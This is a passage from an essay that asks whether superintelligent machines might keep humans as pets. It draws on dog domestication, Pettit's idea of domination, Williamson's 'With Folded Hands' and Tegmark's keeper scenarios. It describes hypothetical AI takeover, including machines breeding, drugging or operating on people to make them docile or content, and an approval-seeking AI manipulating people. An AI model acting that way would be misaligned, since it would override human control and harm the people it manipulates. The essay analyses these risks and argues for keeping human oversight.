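where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and *h*² is the share of the trait's variation that parents pass on through additive genetic effects. Suppose *h*² is 0.3 for docility, and only the most docile fifth of people may have children. Those parents are about 1.4 standard deviations above average, so each generation gains 0.42. After five generations, or about 140 years, the average person would be more docile than 98 per cent of people today. A keeper in a hurry could use drugs or propaganda instead, or follow Warwick's machines, which trim their labourers' brains.

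Selective breeding also serves the owner's taste at the animal's expense. Breeders gave bulldogs such large heads and narrow hips that vets had delivered more than four-fifths of litters by Caesarean section, according to a British survey published in 2010. The breeders liked bulldogs and meant them no harm. A machine that favoured some human trait, such as curiosity or gratitude, could breed people to exaggerate it, also with no ill intent.

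Pets can be disposed of, a risk that comforting versions of this scenario omit. American shelters killed roughly 600,000 cats and dogs in 2024, according to Shelter Animals Count. Many had owners who had moved house, fallen ill or run out of money. An immortal machine might avoid those troubles, but its makers, or the machine itself, might replace it with a newer model that has no goal of keeping pets.

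### Why dogs are a poor guide

Dogs have lived with people for at least 14,000 years, which is several thousand dog generations. In that time people kept the dogs they liked, and dogs became very good at winning human affection. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues reported that when dogs and their owners gaze at each other, both show a rise in oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and babies. They found no such effect in hand-raised wolves. Dogs seem to benefit from the feelings people have for their own children.

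No machine has bred people for company, and a machine has no feelings for offspring that a human face could trigger unless its makers or its training put them there. People's kindness to dogs is therefore very weak evidence about whether machines would be kind to people.

People can love a pet whose species has no long history of being bred for companionship. Some owners adore their tortoises and parrots, which nobody has bred for thousands of years to be good company. But the owner has to want a companion, so the comparison with pets is weak mainly because there may be nobody in the machine who wants company.

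At present people are the breeders, and language models are in the position of the early dogs. Developers train the models partly on which answers people prefer, and they withdraw models that customers dislike. This gives some support to Wozniak's optimism, because a machine shaped to please people might go on trying to please them after it had taken control. But if its objective was people's approval, it might have a reason to breed or drug them into contentment so that they would approve of everything.

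### The kindly master

Suppose the machine avoided all this, fed and healed everyone, let them marry and have children as they liked, and hardly ever interfered. Whether anything would still be wrong depends on what freedom is.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom is the absence of *domination*. He defines domination as being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even when that power is used kindly or not at all. He rejects the common view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them, and uses an old example to explain why. A slave with a kindly master may go through life without a single order or blow, but he is still a slave, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and only the master's own mood prevents it.

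Pettit later used the example of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald adores his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything. But the law of the time gives him the last word on everything, so she has to flatter him and hide what he wouldn't like. He calls her his squirrel and his skylark, and her trouble is almost exactly that of a cherished pet.

Interference without domination is also possible on this account. In another of Pettit's examples, a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend may refuse him a drink tonight, but the man set the terms and can end the arrangement tomorrow. People who asked a machine to restrain them would likewise remain free if they could end the restraint.

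The American philosopher Matthew Kramer objects with a case that could also describe a superintelligence. A giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, could rule them all but prefers to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose almost no freedom if there is almost no chance that the giant will interfere. Pettit would answer that they live as they please only because the giant lets them.

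Even if Kramer is right, the giant might not stay in his cave forever. If a kind machine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning unkind each year, the chance of it doing so within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. Slaves with kind owners knew this risk well. In *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the good-natured Mr Shelby sells Tom to pay his debts. A machine whose kindness could never change would remove the risk, but if people couldn't change its idea of kindness either, the result would be a lock-in.

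### The case for comfort

Someone who holds that only welfare matters can reply that slaves' lives were usually terrible because their masters were not kind. Without the hunger, whippings and sales, it is less obvious what a slave would have to complain about. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and many of them already depend on the goodwill of a landlord or an official. A healthy, secure life under a machine would be an enormous improvement for them, and it would be odd to tell a mother to refuse a malaria cure for her child because she had no say in choosing the doctor.

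This is a strong argument for taking the comfort if the only alternative is poverty. It is weaker if people could have the same comfort without giving up control. It also assumes that losing control does not itself reduce welfare, and some evidence suggests that it does. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin told residents on one floor of an American nursing home that they were responsible for their own lives, and gave each of them a plant to look after. On another floor they told residents that the staff would take care of them, and nurses watered their plants. Eighteen months later, 7 of 47 people in the first group had died, and 13 of 44 in the second. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. In a similar study by Richard Schulz, elderly residents who could decide when students visited them did better while the visits lasted, but declined after the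 visits stopped. People who had once run their own affairs might find a machine's care harder to bear than their grandchildren would.

Whether humans kept as pets would live well also depends on what counts as welfare. Musk warned Tyson that a machine told to maximise happiness might capture everyone and inject their brains with dopamine and serotonin. If welfare is only pleasant feeling, those people would have plenty of it. If it also includes friendship, achievement and knowing the truth about one's life, they would have very little. Most people who defend a comfortable life as pets probably mean this broader kind of welfare, but it is much harder for a machine to measure.

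### "With Folded Hands"

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. The robots, black, soft-spoken machines called humanoids, arrive in an American town with a Prime Directive, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes as "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They do all the work for free. They also take over driving and cooking, because cars and kitchen knives are dangerous, and install doors that only humanoids can open. People end up sitting with their hands folded because there is nothing left they are allowed to do.

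The directive requires the humanoids to obey, but they follow an order only if it is safe, and almost nothing is perfectly safe. Parents accept scraped knees because a child protected from every fall wouldn't learn to manage alone. The humanoids don't aim to make people independent, so they have no reason to allow any risk.

The humanoids treat unhappiness as one more harm. Their inventor, who has come to hate them, tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of having built them. Underhill, a salesman and the story's main character, sees this and hurriedly assures his humanoid that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. He treats it as Nora treats Torvald. A survey of the town afterwards would find everyone content, partly because of the surgery and partly because people fear it. The views about freedom and welfare therefore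 agree on this story, unless welfare means only pleasant feelings.

### Three keepers from Tegmark

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen possible outcomes for people and superintelligent machines, and in three of them machines are humans' keepers. In the *benevolent dictator* scenario, everyone knows that an AI runs the world. It has abolished disease, poverty and crime, and has divided the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, including pious and hedonistic ones. People may move between sectors, but they may not harm others, make weapons, escape surveillance or build a rival AI in any of them. Most people like the arrangement, though some find their lives hollow or resent having no say in humanity's future.

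The *protector god* instead steers events towards human happiness so discreetly that many people doubt it exists, somewhat as Asimov's Machines did. To stay hidden, it has to allow some suffering that it could have prevented. The *zookeeper* keeps some people alive and meets their basic needs, but they feel like zoo animals and lament it.

Judged by welfare alone, the dictator probably ranks first, then the god, then the zookeeper. Someone who cared only about feeling free would choose the god. All three dominate people in Pettit's sense, and the god may do so most completely, because people can't object to a ruler they don't know they have. The dictator's subjects could at least petition it and move between sectors, though they couldn't escape its rule.

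### Who decides, who can appeal and who can leave

Many creatures live under the control of someone stronger, but their positions differ a good deal. The table describes those positions in a reasonably well-run country.

| | Who decides? | Who can appeal? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | The owner | Other people, on its behalf | Nobody, unless it escapes |
| Child | The parents, within the law | The child, relatives, teachers | The child, by growing up |
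| Citizen | A government that citizens can vote out | The citizen, in court or in public | The citizen, if another country agrees |
| Protected wild animal | The animal from day to day, officials about its territory | Other people, on its behalf | The animal, but protection may end at the boundary |

Other people can protect a pet from its owner, but people kept by machines might have no such protection. If an owner starves a dog, a neighbour can report him and a court can take the dog away, because other people are the owner's equals and some of them care about dogs. If a single machine ruled everything, it would have no equal that could step in. Several machines might check one another if some of them cared how the others treated people.

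A child's position is better than a pet's mainly because it is temporary. Parents gradually give up control, and good ones try to make themselves unnecessary. In Toronto, Hinton showed a slide saying that maternal AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", which suggests that the baby in his analogy never becomes the mother's equal. A child who stays an infant for life, with no relatives or courts to turn to, is in much the same position as a pet with a very devoted owner.

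People who would rather be left alone than looked after might prefer the wild animal's position. A similar arrangement already exists between human societies. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have driven visitors away with arrows. The islanders run their own lives completely, without the state's medicine or schools, and seem to want it that way, as far as outsiders can tell from a distance. But they had no part in making the policy, and a future government could reverse it, so they too live as they do partly because someone stronger allows it.

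Only the citizen has an answer of her own in every column, because the government cannot simply ignore her vote or the courts. A well-meaning machine could offer people something similar by binding itself to obey a human court, or by giving them territory it had no means of entering. Either arrangement would protect them only if the machine could not reverse it. People could build in that limit more easily while they still controlled the machine than obtain it afterwards.
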